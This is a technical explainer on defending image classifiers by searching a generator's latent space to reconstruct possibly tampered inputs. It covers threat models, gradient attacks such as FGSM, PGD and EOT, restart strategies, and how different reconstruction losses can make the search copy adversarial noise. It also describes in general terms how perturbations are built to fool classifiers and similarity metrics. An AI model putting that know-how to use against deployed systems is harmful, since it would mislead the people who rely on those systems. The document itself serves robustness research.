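# Reconstructing images by searching a generator's latent space, and how the search can fit adversarial noise

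## Generators, latent vectors and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a digital image as a list of numbers and outputs a label. Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, receives a picture of a horse. The picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all, each from 0 to 255. An attacker shifts every number up or down by at most 8, which is 8/255 of the full range. A person still sees the same horse, but the classifier labels the altered picture an airplane.

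A defender who suspects that a picture has been tampered with can try to reconstruct it using a generator, a network trained on ordinary photographs to turn a vector of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The defender searches for the latent vector whose output best matches the picture, then gives the classifier that output, the reconstruction, instead of the picture. If the generator can reproduce the subject of the picture but not the attacker's changes, the classifier receives a clean image. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) describes an early version of this latent search, also called inversion. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the search with a newer kind of generator in a defence named CMAP.

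### The perturbation and its size

The clean image is x, with its pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the attacker's change is δ. The classifier receives x + δ, and δ is an adversarial perturbation if it is small and the classifier mislabels the sum.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation δ in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, so the attacker in the example has an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), and a common bound on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two bounds allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 bound. Under that ℓ2 bound, an attacker could change every value by a little over 2/255, or change a single value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ bound.

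Papers do not always report perturbation sizes on the same scale. Some authors let pixel values run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, and some divide the ℓ2 figure by the number of pixels. Samangouei and colleagues ran their main tests at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, about 76 steps out of 255, largely on handwritten digits, which are almost pure black and white and stay legible under heavy noise.

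*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. The model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96m, though each value moves by only about 3 percent of its range. Random noise of the same size tends to cancel out in the sum. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. On this account, the classifier's weights determine the direction of δ, even though δ may look like noise.

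### Attackers, attacks and scores

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, can change and knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the same criteria in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In the work on latent search, the attacker usually wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and sometimes a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker must keep δ within a stated norm bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such bounds match real threats imperfectly, but defend them as a minimum, arguing that a system that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

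A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, and typically submits images to the classifier, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, and looks for a δ that fools the substitute and may also fool the original. Carlini and colleagues follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) let the defender keep secret only the random numbers that the defence draws while it runs, and assume that the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. This exception matters for latent search because the search starts from randomly drawn latent vectors. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to target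 the defence and the classifier together.

Four attacks come up often. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the classifier's loss J with respect to the image and takes a single step along its sign, δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where y is the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the allowed bound after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. AutoAttack, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the classifier.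 Expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), handles randomness in a defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

A defended classifier is scored on standard accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated norm and bound. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images for which no permitted δ causes an error, but computing that is usually intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which the attack fails. A stronger attack can only lower this count, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the ideal figure, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack for this reason and also invites adaptive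 attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) also reports AutoAttack accuracy, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### From latent vector to image

Latent search is a form of purification, which processes an input to remove any perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it partly by the absence of retraining. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. The capabilities of a purifier based on latent search depend heavily on its generator, and researchers have tried several kinds.

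A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G makes images from latent vectors z, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, while the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. After training, only G is needed, and one pass of z through its layers produces an image. In Defense-GAN's generator for handwritten digits, the first layer expands z into 4,096 numbers, three more layers turn these into an image, and a final function maps every value to the range from 0 to 1. The latent vector is much shorter than the image. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) uses 32 latent numbers for handwritten digits and 64 for CIFAR-10 images, where each latent number corresponds to 48 pixel values on average.

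A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a generator by learning to compress images. An encoder network maps an image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder network maps a sample from that distribution back to an image. Training penalises differences between the decoded image and the original, and between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard one. The second penalty keeps the latent vectors of real images roughly where draws from a standard Gaussian fall, so one can generate a new image by drawing z from the standard Gaussian and running only the decoder. As with a GAN, the latent vector is usually far smaller than the image, and Chen and colleagues used the same sizes for a VAE-based defence as for the GAN.

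Diffusion models work by undoing noise. In the version that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use, training mixes a photograph x with Gaussian noise n in varying proportions,

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n,

where α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, until almost nothing of the photograph remains. A network learns to estimate, for each noise level, the direction in which a noisy image would have to change to become more probable. Generation starts from pure noise and follows these estimates through many small steps to a finished image. The starting noise plays the part of the latent vector, and it has exactly as many numbers as the image: 3,072 for CIFAR-10, against the 64 of the GAN. Many diffusion models also add fresh noise at every step, in which case one starting point can lead to different images. Deterministic versions follow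 a fixed path from each starting point.

A consistency model reduces that fixed path to one step. All points on a deterministic path from noise to image lead to the same image, so training pushes a network f to return that image from any of them: f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s) for any two points xₜ and xₛ on one path. Developers can distil such a network from a finished diffusion model or train it from scratch. Given pure noise, it produces an image in a single evaluation. The latent vector is again as large as the image, and in CMAP it begins as Gaussian noise of scale 80, much larger than the pixel values. Zhang and colleagues chose this type of generator because each latent vector determines one image, and because a single evaluation takes little enough computation to repeat at every step of a search.

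DiffPure (Nie et al.) purifies a suspect image without any search. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image to overwhelm the perturbation, then runs the denoising steps on the result. Latent search instead starts from noise unrelated to the suspect image and uses that image only as the target to match.

### The hope and the difficulty

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can output. The range of a GAN with 64 latent numbers is very thin, because small changes to z can move any given output in at most 64 independent directions out of 3,072. A diffusion or consistency model has as many latent numbers as pixel values, so its latent dimension doesn't impose such a limit, although training still makes some outputs far more likely than others.

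Latent search relies on a guess about where images lie relative to this range. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to it, since the generator trained on images like them, and perturbed images to lie further away. Chen and colleagues call the broader idea the on-manifold conjecture, which holds that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images and that adversarial perturbations push them off it. If that is right, and the generator's range follows the surface closely, then the representation error, the distance from a clean image x to the nearest image in the range, is small, while δ points mostly away from the range. The nearest image in the range to x + δ will then lie close to x, so finding it will remove most of the perturbation without requiring knowledge of δ. Experiments are needed to determine how far real perturbations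 behave this way.

The difficulty is that the defender never has x. The defender has x + δ, does not know δ, and often cannot tell whether anyone has tampered with the image at all, so the search can only compare its output G(z) with x + δ. If squared error measures the match, the quantity to minimise is

‖G(z) − (x + δ)‖² = ‖G(z) − x‖² − 2⟨G(z) − x, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖².

The defender wants ‖G(z) − x‖² to be small, and ‖δ‖² does not depend on z. The problem is the inner product ⟨G(z) − x, δ⟩, which is positive when the reconstruction departs from x in the direction of δ, and then lowers the total. The search can therefore reduce its error by copying whatever part of the perturbation the generator can reproduce. A perfect reconstruction of the clean horse would leave an error of ‖δ‖², or about 0.001 per value if every value has moved by the full 8/255, while a perfect reconstruction of the tampered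 horse would leave no error. If the generator's range contains x + δ, or a point very near it, a sufficiently thorough search may well find it, and the classifier will again label the reconstructed horse an airplane.

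## How the latent search works

Latent search turns reconstruction into an optimisation problem. Let u be the image that reaches the defender, which is x if nobody has tampered with it and x + δ if somebody has. The defender looks for the latent vector whose output lies closest to u:

min over z of ‖G(z) − u‖².

For an untouched image x, the defender searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖². Samangouei and colleagues use this squared error, but other distances can replace it. No formula gives the minimising z, because G is a stack of nonlinear layers that nobody can invert algebraically, so the defender starts from a guess and improves it in small steps.

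### One step, repeated

Training adjusts a generator's weights to suit a whole collection of images. The search freezes the weights and adjusts only z, to suit one image. At each step the generator turns the current z into an image, and the computer takes the difference d = G(z) − u, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 errors. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each latent number moved slightly. The result is the gradient

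∇_z ‖G(z) − u‖² = 2 J(z)ᵀ d,

where J(z), the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each pixel value changes with each latent number. The defender moves z a small distance against this gradient and repeats the step L times. The whole procedure then runs again from other random vectors, R starts in all, and the defender keeps the best result.

```
input: image u, frozen generator G, step size η
for i = 1, ..., R:
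    z ← random draw from the generator's latent distribution
    repeat L times:
        loss ← ‖G(z) − u‖²
        z ← z − η · (gradient of loss with respect to z)
    record z and ‖G(z) − u‖²
return G(z) for the recorded z with the lowest loss
```

A step of size η changes the output image by roughly −2η J Jᵀ d. If the defender edited the pixels directly, the change would be proportional to −d, and the image would move straight toward u, perturbation included. The factor J Jᵀ keeps only the part of that correction that the generator can make by moving z slightly. In *D-Flow*, Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) derived this factor for ideally trained diffusion models and for the related flow-matching models, which learn a velocity field that carries noise to images. They found that it favours the directions in which plausible images vary most. In one of their searches, they set the model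 to draw bulbuls, a family of songbirds, and the intermediate images showed several recognisable kinds of bulbul on the way to the target. Such a search should get shape and colour right before fine pixel patterns.

### Local minima and restarts

If G only multiplied z by a matrix, the loss would be convex, with a single valley, and small enough downhill steps from any start would lead to its lowest point. Real generators are nonlinear, so the loss has separate valleys and flat stretches.

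The search can get stuck on a poor match. Suppose a generator has one latent number, which sets the horizontal position of a white bar on a black background, and the input shows a grey bar at position 5 and a white bar at position 20. The best match puts the generated bar at 20. A search that starts near 5 settles on the grey bar, because moving a little to either side reduces the overlap and raises the error. This is a local minimum, and more small steps won't get the search out of it. A search that starts at 12 may not move at all, because the generated bar overlaps neither bar in the input and a small shift doesn't change the error.

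Early work on GANs tested how often the search fails by using target images that the generator itself had produced. A perfect match certainly exists for such an image, so any failure is a failure of the search. Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran 1,000 such trials on a GAN whose 100 latent numbers each lay between −1 and 1. They wrote that they knew of no theoretical reason why gradient descent should find the original vector. After 100,000 updates, plain gradient descent had found it in 98 percent of trials, by their strictest criterion.

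Ordinary clipping, which sets any number outside the permitted interval to the nearest endpoint, raised the success rate only to 98.4 percent. In the trials that still failed, some latent numbers were stuck at −1 or 1. Lipton and Tripathi then tried stochastic clipping, which replaces such a number with a random value from the interval, and recovered all 1,000 vectors. This method requires a bounded latent space, so it does not carry over directly to the Gaussian latent vectors of most later generators.

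They also searched 1,000 times for an image that the GAN had not produced. The recovered vectors were nearly identical, with an average difference about 1,600 times smaller than that between random vectors. So the valleys seem to have caused little trouble for this small GAN.

The search worked less uniformly on larger generators. In 2019, Webster, Rabin and colleagues used it to test whether generators had memorised their training images (*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*). They replaced plain gradient descent with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and needed about 50 steps per image where earlier researchers had needed about 500. On photographs of faces, a single start per image found an acceptable match for 97 percent of one GAN's training images, but only 68 percent for another GAN, which they call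 MESCH. With ten starts per image, MESCH's rate rose to 98 percent for training images and from 67 to 99 percent for images outside the training set.

MESCH failed on about one image in fifty even with ten starts. If every start had an independent 68 percent chance of success on every image, all ten would fail on only about one image in 90,000. Some images are evidently much harder than others, either because few starting points lead to a good match or because no good match exists. Webster and colleagues note that switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each latent number, also helped with MESCH. For one GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms, the search could not exactly recover any of the GAN's own images. They suspected that many local minima were the cause and left generators with this problem out of their analysis, so their high success rates apply only to generators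 whose own images could be recovered.

When the search fails, the defence produces a wrong picture and often a wrong label. Samangouei and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with L = 100 steps per start. They used an FGSM attack of size 0.3, computed on a substitute classifier, and trained the defended classifier on reconstructions.

| Random starts (R) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
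|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.896 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.946 |

The classifier mislabelled 30 percent of unattacked digits when the search used one start. Much of the low accuracy under attack therefore came from the search often ending on a poor likeness of the digit, not from the perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, ten starts raised accuracy under the same attack only from 0.350 to 0.481. Samangouei and colleagues point out that noise of this size makes the clothing hard even for a person to classify, and a better search cannot recover details hidden by the noise.

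A further step refines the current match within its valley, while a restart may begin the search in a better valley. In two comparisons from the Defense-GAN experiments, using more starts gave higher accuracy under attack for the same total number of gradient steps. With 500 steps in total, five starts of 100 steps gave an accuracy of 0.820, and ten starts of 50 gave 0.852. With 2,000 steps in total, ten starts of 200 gave 0.921, and twenty starts of 100 gave 0.946. Another drawback of very long runs is that they begin to reproduce the perturbation.

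Restarts also add little time, because separate starts can run in parallel on a graphics processor, while the steps within each start must run one after another. With 50 steps, Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.137 seconds per image for one start and 0.209 seconds for twenty, about one and a half times as long.

Keeping the best of R starts carries a risk. The defender can rank the candidates only by their distance from u, so for an attacked image the defender picks the candidate closest to x + δ, which is not necessarily the closest to x. Ranking by distance from x + δ and ranking by distance from x will largely agree as long as the candidates differ mainly because some show the wrong digit. Once all the candidates show the right digit, the defender may start to pick the ones that copied more of δ.

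### Random draws, encoders and warm starts

The simplest starting point is a random draw from the latent distribution, but it contains no information about u. An encoder like a VAE's can guess z directly from u. A defender can start the search from this guess, or take it as final and replace hundreds of steps with one pass. Webster and colleagues took the guess as final for their generators that were trained jointly with an encoder.

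MagNet, a 2017 defence by Meng and Chen and Defense-GAN's main rival at the time, also relied on a single pass, through an autoencoder. Samangouei and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits. Under a white-box FGSM attack, one classifier's accuracy was 0.988 with Defense-GAN and 0.191 with MagNet, and they credited the search for much of the advantage. But an attacker can compute gradients through an encoder in a single backward pass, whereas a 200-step loop obstructs that computation, so the white-box gap partly reflects how hard the loop was to attack. The black-box comparison avoids this problem because the attacker never computes gradients through the defence. The gap there was smaller but still large, at 0.931 against 0.694 for the same classifier. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search either, because the two defences also used different generative networks.

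Diffusion and flow-matching models come with a rough encoder of their own. Running a deterministic sampler backwards from a given image yields an estimate of the noise that would generate it. Ronai, Kulikov and Michaeli (2025), in *FlowOpt*, note that small errors accumulate along the backward path and spoil the reconstruction. They therefore use the backward estimate as a starting point and refine it by search. Ben-Hamu and colleagues mix the estimate z_back with fresh Gaussian noise n,

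z₀ = √α · z_back + √(1 − α) · n,

and report faster convergence when the input already reveals much of the wanted image. Wan, Devera and colleagues (2025), in *FMPlug*, likewise exploit the similarity between the degraded image and the wanted one to warm up the search. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) goes further and drops the per-image search altogether: it builds the starting noise by retrieval and inversion.

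These researchers mostly wanted to edit, sharpen or complete images, so staying close to the input helped them. In purification, starting too close to the input can preserve the perturbation. Ben-Hamu and colleagues observe that, under mild assumptions, each image has exactly one starting point in a flow model. An exact backward run from x + δ would therefore find the starting point of x + δ itself. The loss would be zero before the search began, and the reconstruction would contain the whole perturbation. Blending in fresh noise removes some of the information about x + δ, and a random draw removes all of it, though the search then takes longer. An encoder has a related weakness, because it is another neural network that a perturbation can mislead.

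### The cost of searching through a diffusion model

With a GAN, each step of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator. A diffusion or flow-matching model produces an image through a chain of network evaluations, often dozens of them. To find how the finished image depends on the starting noise, backpropagation must go back through the whole chain using the intermediate results of every evaluation, so memory use grows with the length of the chain. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, but this takes more time. The sampler must also be deterministic, because otherwise the same starting noise could give a different loss each time.

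In 2024, Ben-Hamu and colleagues backpropagated through a chain of only six evaluations, with checkpointing. A search still typically took 5 to 15 minutes per sample, and could take 30 to 40 minutes with their large text-to-image and text-to-audio models. Ronai and colleagues say the method takes about 15 minutes for a single image of 128 × 128 pixels, even with a small model.

One solution is to shorten the chain. *DMPlug* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole denoising process as a single function of the starting noise, much as Defense-GAN treats its generator, and cuts the process to three steps. Three steps are too few to generate good pictures from random noise, but the search still produced good reconstructions. Jia, Liu and Wang (2026) measured this difference in *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews*. They took images that a diffusion model had generated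 in many steps, then adjusted only the starting noise of a frozen three-step version to make its output match. On CIFAR-10, 200 updates raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of closeness, from 17.0 to 37.4 decibels. The typical pixel error fell from about 36 to between 3 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The targets in that experiment were images produced by a model of the same kind, and each search began from the target's own original noise, so the task was easier than matching an arbitrary photograph. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a three-step model trained only on bedrooms reconstructed a human face from a noisy picture with most of its pixels missing. Such accuracy is useful in image restoration. In purification, it helps preserve the picture but could also preserve much of the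 attacker's change, because an error of 3 or 4 steps is smaller than a perturbation of 8.

Other researchers avoid backpropagating through the chain. Ronai and colleagues leave the Jacobian out of the gradient step and update the noise by

z ← z − η (f(z) − u),

where f is the complete chain from noise to image. They call f a black box, since the method only needs to run it forwards. The update is cruder than a true gradient step, but it let them search through FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, two large text-to-image models, for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They prove that the updates converge to the one correct starting noise if two conditions hold. Moving the noise in some direction must always move the output partly in the same direction, and η must stay below a bound that depends on the model. From sampled pairs of noise vectors they estimated this bound at 0.0027 for FLUX and 0.0167 for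 Stable Diffusion 3. On the latter, a step size of 0.01 converged and 0.04 did not. Where the conditions hold, local minima are not a concern and restarts are unnecessary. A sample of pairs cannot establish that they hold everywhere, however.

*SONIC* (2025), a method for filling in missing parts of an image, also avoids the backward pass by approximating the path from noise to image as a straight line. MS-Flow keeps the gradients but splits the path into segments and optimises the points where they join, which reduces memory use, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers*.

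Even with these measures, the search is not reliable on damaged inputs. *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* (2026) describes DMPlug as sensitive to noise because it treats reconstruction only as optimisation. *Saving Foundation Flow-Matching Priors for Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that large general-purpose flow models guide reconstruction less well than models trained on a single kind of image, and less well even than untrained networks. It proposes combining guidance from the input with a penalty that keeps the starting noise Gaussian. *Latent Refinement via Flow Matching for Training-free Linear Inverse Problem Solving* (Askari, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from an encoder's latent vector with noise added and corrects the path towards the input at every step of a single run, instead of searching for the starting noise.

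### The loop in CMAP

CMAP's consistency model avoids the long chain, so each step of the search costs one forward and one backward pass, as with a GAN.

Zhang and colleagues first draw K latent vectors from the model's Gaussian latent distribution. The model turns them into K images, and the loss averages how far these images are from u, in pixel values and in local structure. A further term penalises the K vectors if their mean and spread drift from those of the original Gaussian. The defender backpropagates the combined loss, updates all K vectors together, and repeats this for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 or 300 steps on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. The classifier then labels all K final images, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

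The K vectors resemble Defense-GAN's R restarts, since each starts from its own random draw and may end in a different local minimum. But they are not independent searches, because the penalty on their mean and spread ties them together. CMAP also gives every vector a vote instead of selecting the closest match, so the other vectors have to outvote any that end in a poor local minimum. This may partly explain why very small K performs badly. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.1 percent with K = 2, 87.3 percent with K = 5 and 88.7 percent with K = 10.

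The loop can run on other generators, with very different results. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained a standard accuracy of 92.8 percent with a VAE but only 45.8 percent with a recent GAN. They think the GAN's latent space is too irregular for stable optimisation. This is plausible, since the search also failed to recover the bedroom GAN's own images. The score could also be low because the GAN cannot produce close matches to many real photographs. Running the loop on images the GAN itself generated, as Lipton and Tripathi did with theirs, would help separate the two explanations.

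With K = 10, CMAP takes 35 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. In that time, the model generates about 2,000 images and backpropagates through each one. A 50-step sampler would need about 100,000 network evaluations for the same search. DiffPure, which does not search, takes 7 seconds. The difference is smaller on ImageNet-100, where CMAP with K = 5 takes 63 seconds and DiffPure takes 41. Another diffusion purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times, takes 171 seconds.

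Time grows more slowly than K because the processor handles the vectors in parallel. On CIFAR-10, going from 2 vectors to 20 raises the time from 19 to 60 seconds. Zhang and colleagues write that going from 5 to 10 vectors on ImageNet-100 more than doubles memory use, but their measurements show a rise of about 4 percent, from 6,220 to 6,458 mebibytes. The time rises more, from 63 to 107 seconds. To save time, they suggest starting with a small K and adding vectors only when the resulting labels disagree or something else marks the image as suspicious.

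## The losses that compare the reconstruction with the input

The search can use any loss with a computable gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the generated image, the gradient with respect to the latent vector z is J(z)ᵀg, where J(z) is the generator's Jacobian. J(z) doesn't depend on the loss, so the choice of loss affects this gradient only through g, which determines how strongly and in which direction the search pushes each pixel value. When the input contains a perturbation, some losses push the generated image toward reproducing it much more strongly than others.

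### Squared and absolute error

Let d = G(z) − u be the error, as before, and n the number of values. The two standard pixel losses, with their contributions to the gradient, are

squared error: (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ², with gᵢ = 2dᵢ/n

absolute error: (1/n) Σᵢ |dᵢ|, with gᵢ = sign(dᵢ)/n.

Both losses compare the images one value at a time. Shuffling the pixels of the two images in the same way would change neither loss, so neither depends on whether the errors form a shape or are scattered across the picture.

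A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a squared error of (8/255)² ≈ 0.00098 and an absolute error of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. For comparison, suppose the search gets the outline of the horse slightly wrong, so that one value in ten is off by 80/255 and the rest are exact.

| Error | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Every value off by 8/255 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| One value in ten off by 80/255 | 0.0098 | 0.031 |

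Correcting the outline lowers squared error ten times as much as copying the perturbation does, while the two changes lower absolute error equally. The gradient of squared error is also ten times as large for a value that is off by 80/255 as for one that is off by 8/255, while the gradient of absolute error is the same size for both. A search with squared error should therefore spend its early steps on large errors and fit the perturbation late. Absolute error pushes the search toward the perturbation at full strength from the start, to the extent that the generator can produce it.

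The search does not stop at the clean image x under either loss. Its next step from there would push the image along δ under squared error and along sign(δ) under absolute error.

Absolute error does have a practical advantage. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, trained the same network with different losses to remove noise from photographs and fill in missing colour values. The network trained on absolute error ended with a lower squared error (0.00043) than the one trained on squared error itself (0.00056). They suspected that training on squared error gets stuck more easily in local minima, and switching a stuck network to the other loss lowered its squared error. The result may not carry over to latent search, which adjusts a latent vector rather than a network's weights, but that search can also get stuck in local minima.

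They also found that squared error left blotches in smooth areas such as sky, because it penalizes small errors so lightly. The blotches are a defect in photo restoration, but a defender might welcome some tolerance of small errors, since the adversarial perturbation is itself a small error.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small neighbourhoods instead of single values. Around each pixel it uses the local means μ of the two images, their local variances σ², and the covariance σ_Gu between them:

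SSIM = (2μ_G μ_u + C₁)/(μ_G² + μ_u² + C₁) × (2σ_Gu + C₂)/(σ_G² + σ_u² + C₂).

The subscript G stands for the generated image and u for the input, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares the pattern of light and dark around the local mean. Identical images score 1, and the loss is 1 − SSIM averaged over the picture.

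SSIM depends heavily on where an error occurs. The table below gives the SSIM for three errors that each change every pixel value by 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual constants (C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009). All three have the same squared error and the same absolute error.

| Change of 8/255 | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Same upward shift everywhere in a flat, bright area (value 0.8) | 0.999 |
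| Up and down in a fine pattern over strong texture (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.988 |
| Up and down in a fine pattern over a flat area | 0.48 |

A uniform change in brightness barely affects the score, but a faint pattern on a smooth background halves it. Adversarial perturbations often look like faint patterns, and many photographs contain smooth backgrounds.

The gradient shows the same thing. From the derivatives that Zhao and colleagues give, the second factor pushes the value at a pixel q in proportion to

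[(u(q) − μ_u) − c · (G(q) − μ_G)] / (σ_G² + σ_u² + C₂),

where c is the current value of that factor. The numerator moves the local pattern of the reconstruction toward the local pattern of the input. The denominator is small wherever both images are smooth. If the reconstruction equals the clean image, the push toward the perturbation is about forty times stronger in the flat area of the example than in the textured one.

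Near strong edges, by contrast, noise barely lowers the score, because the edge accounts for most of the local variance. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with SSIM left halos of noise around edges when the neighbourhoods were wide. Multi-scale SSIM, which combines several neighbourhood sizes, removed the halos, but colours were still dull because a uniform shift barely changes the score. They therefore combined multi-scale SSIM with absolute error, which gave better results than any loss used alone on all nine of their quality measures for the noise-removal task.

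That is a good argument for the mixture in photo restoration, where the training targets were clean photographs and any closer match was an improvement. The latent search tries to match a tampered image, so the sensitivity to fine detail that helped Zhao and colleagues can hurt the defender by making the search fit the adversarial noise.

### LPIPS and learned features

Pixel losses and SSIM are fixed formulas. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network instead. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs, and the distance compares the activations inside it:

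LPIPS(a, b) = Σⱼ 1/(HⱼWⱼ) Σ_{h,w} ‖wⱼ ⊙ (φⱼ(a) − φⱼ(b))‖².

Here φⱼ(a) is the list of activations, or features, of layer j at position (h, w), Hⱼ and Wⱼ are the height and width of that layer, and the weights wⱼ set how much each feature counts (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). The developers fit these weights to human judgments of which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reports that such features match human judgments far better than older formulas, including SSIM. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 of these comparisons on which all the human judges agreed. LPIPS agreed with the judges in 92.4 percent of them, SSIM in 80.8 percent and straight-line pixel distance in 79.7 percent.

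The LPIPS loss is low when a reconstruction has the right edges, textures and parts in about the right places. Pixel changes that leave the features the same don't affect it. Backpropagation computes the gradient g by passing through the feature network before it reaches the generator, so the pixel changes that alter the features most get the most weight.

Those directions are a problem for purification because the attacker chose δ to shift a classifier's internal activations with small pixel changes. If the feature network were the classifier itself, the features of x + δ would be those of an airplane, and a search that matched them closely would reproduce the attack. A feature loss can therefore give a large weight to a small perturbation that squared error would weight lightly.

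The feature network and the classifier are usually different networks, so the danger depends on how much a perturbation made for one also changes the other's output. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on the metrics themselves. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes of at most 0.05 per value that would move an image's features as far as possible from their original values. The changes were close to invisible, but for nearly every ImageNet-100 image they tried, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered copy exceeded 0.5, a value that earlier work associates with visible differences.

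Ghildyal and Liu attacked several metrics in the same way, using the comparisons described above. They altered the picture closer to the original to make the metric rank it as more distant. Their PGD attack could change each value by up to about 4/255, and their one-pixel attack could change a single pixel. The table gives the share of rankings that flipped, counting only those that had agreed with the human judges.

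| Metric | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pixel distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet features) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG features) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS does badly under both attacks, but SSIM is also vulnerable. Like LPIPS, DISTS uses network features, but it blurs them first and compares their statistics over the whole picture. Under PGD it did slightly better than pixel distance, so the weakness varies with how a metric uses its features.

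A test of transfer by Ghildyal and Liu is more relevant to purification. They made 2,726 adversarial examples against LPIPS with AlexNet features, warping each image slightly and then adding a PGD perturbation, and tested other metrics on them. In the strongest version, the examples flipped 43 percent of the correct rankings for LPIPS with VGG features, 26 percent for SSIM and 12 percent for pixel distance. A perturbation made for one network's features therefore transfers to another's fairly often. These attacks targeted a similarity metric, however. A perturbation that targets a classifier could transfer to LPIPS more weakly, or more strongly if the two networks are alike.

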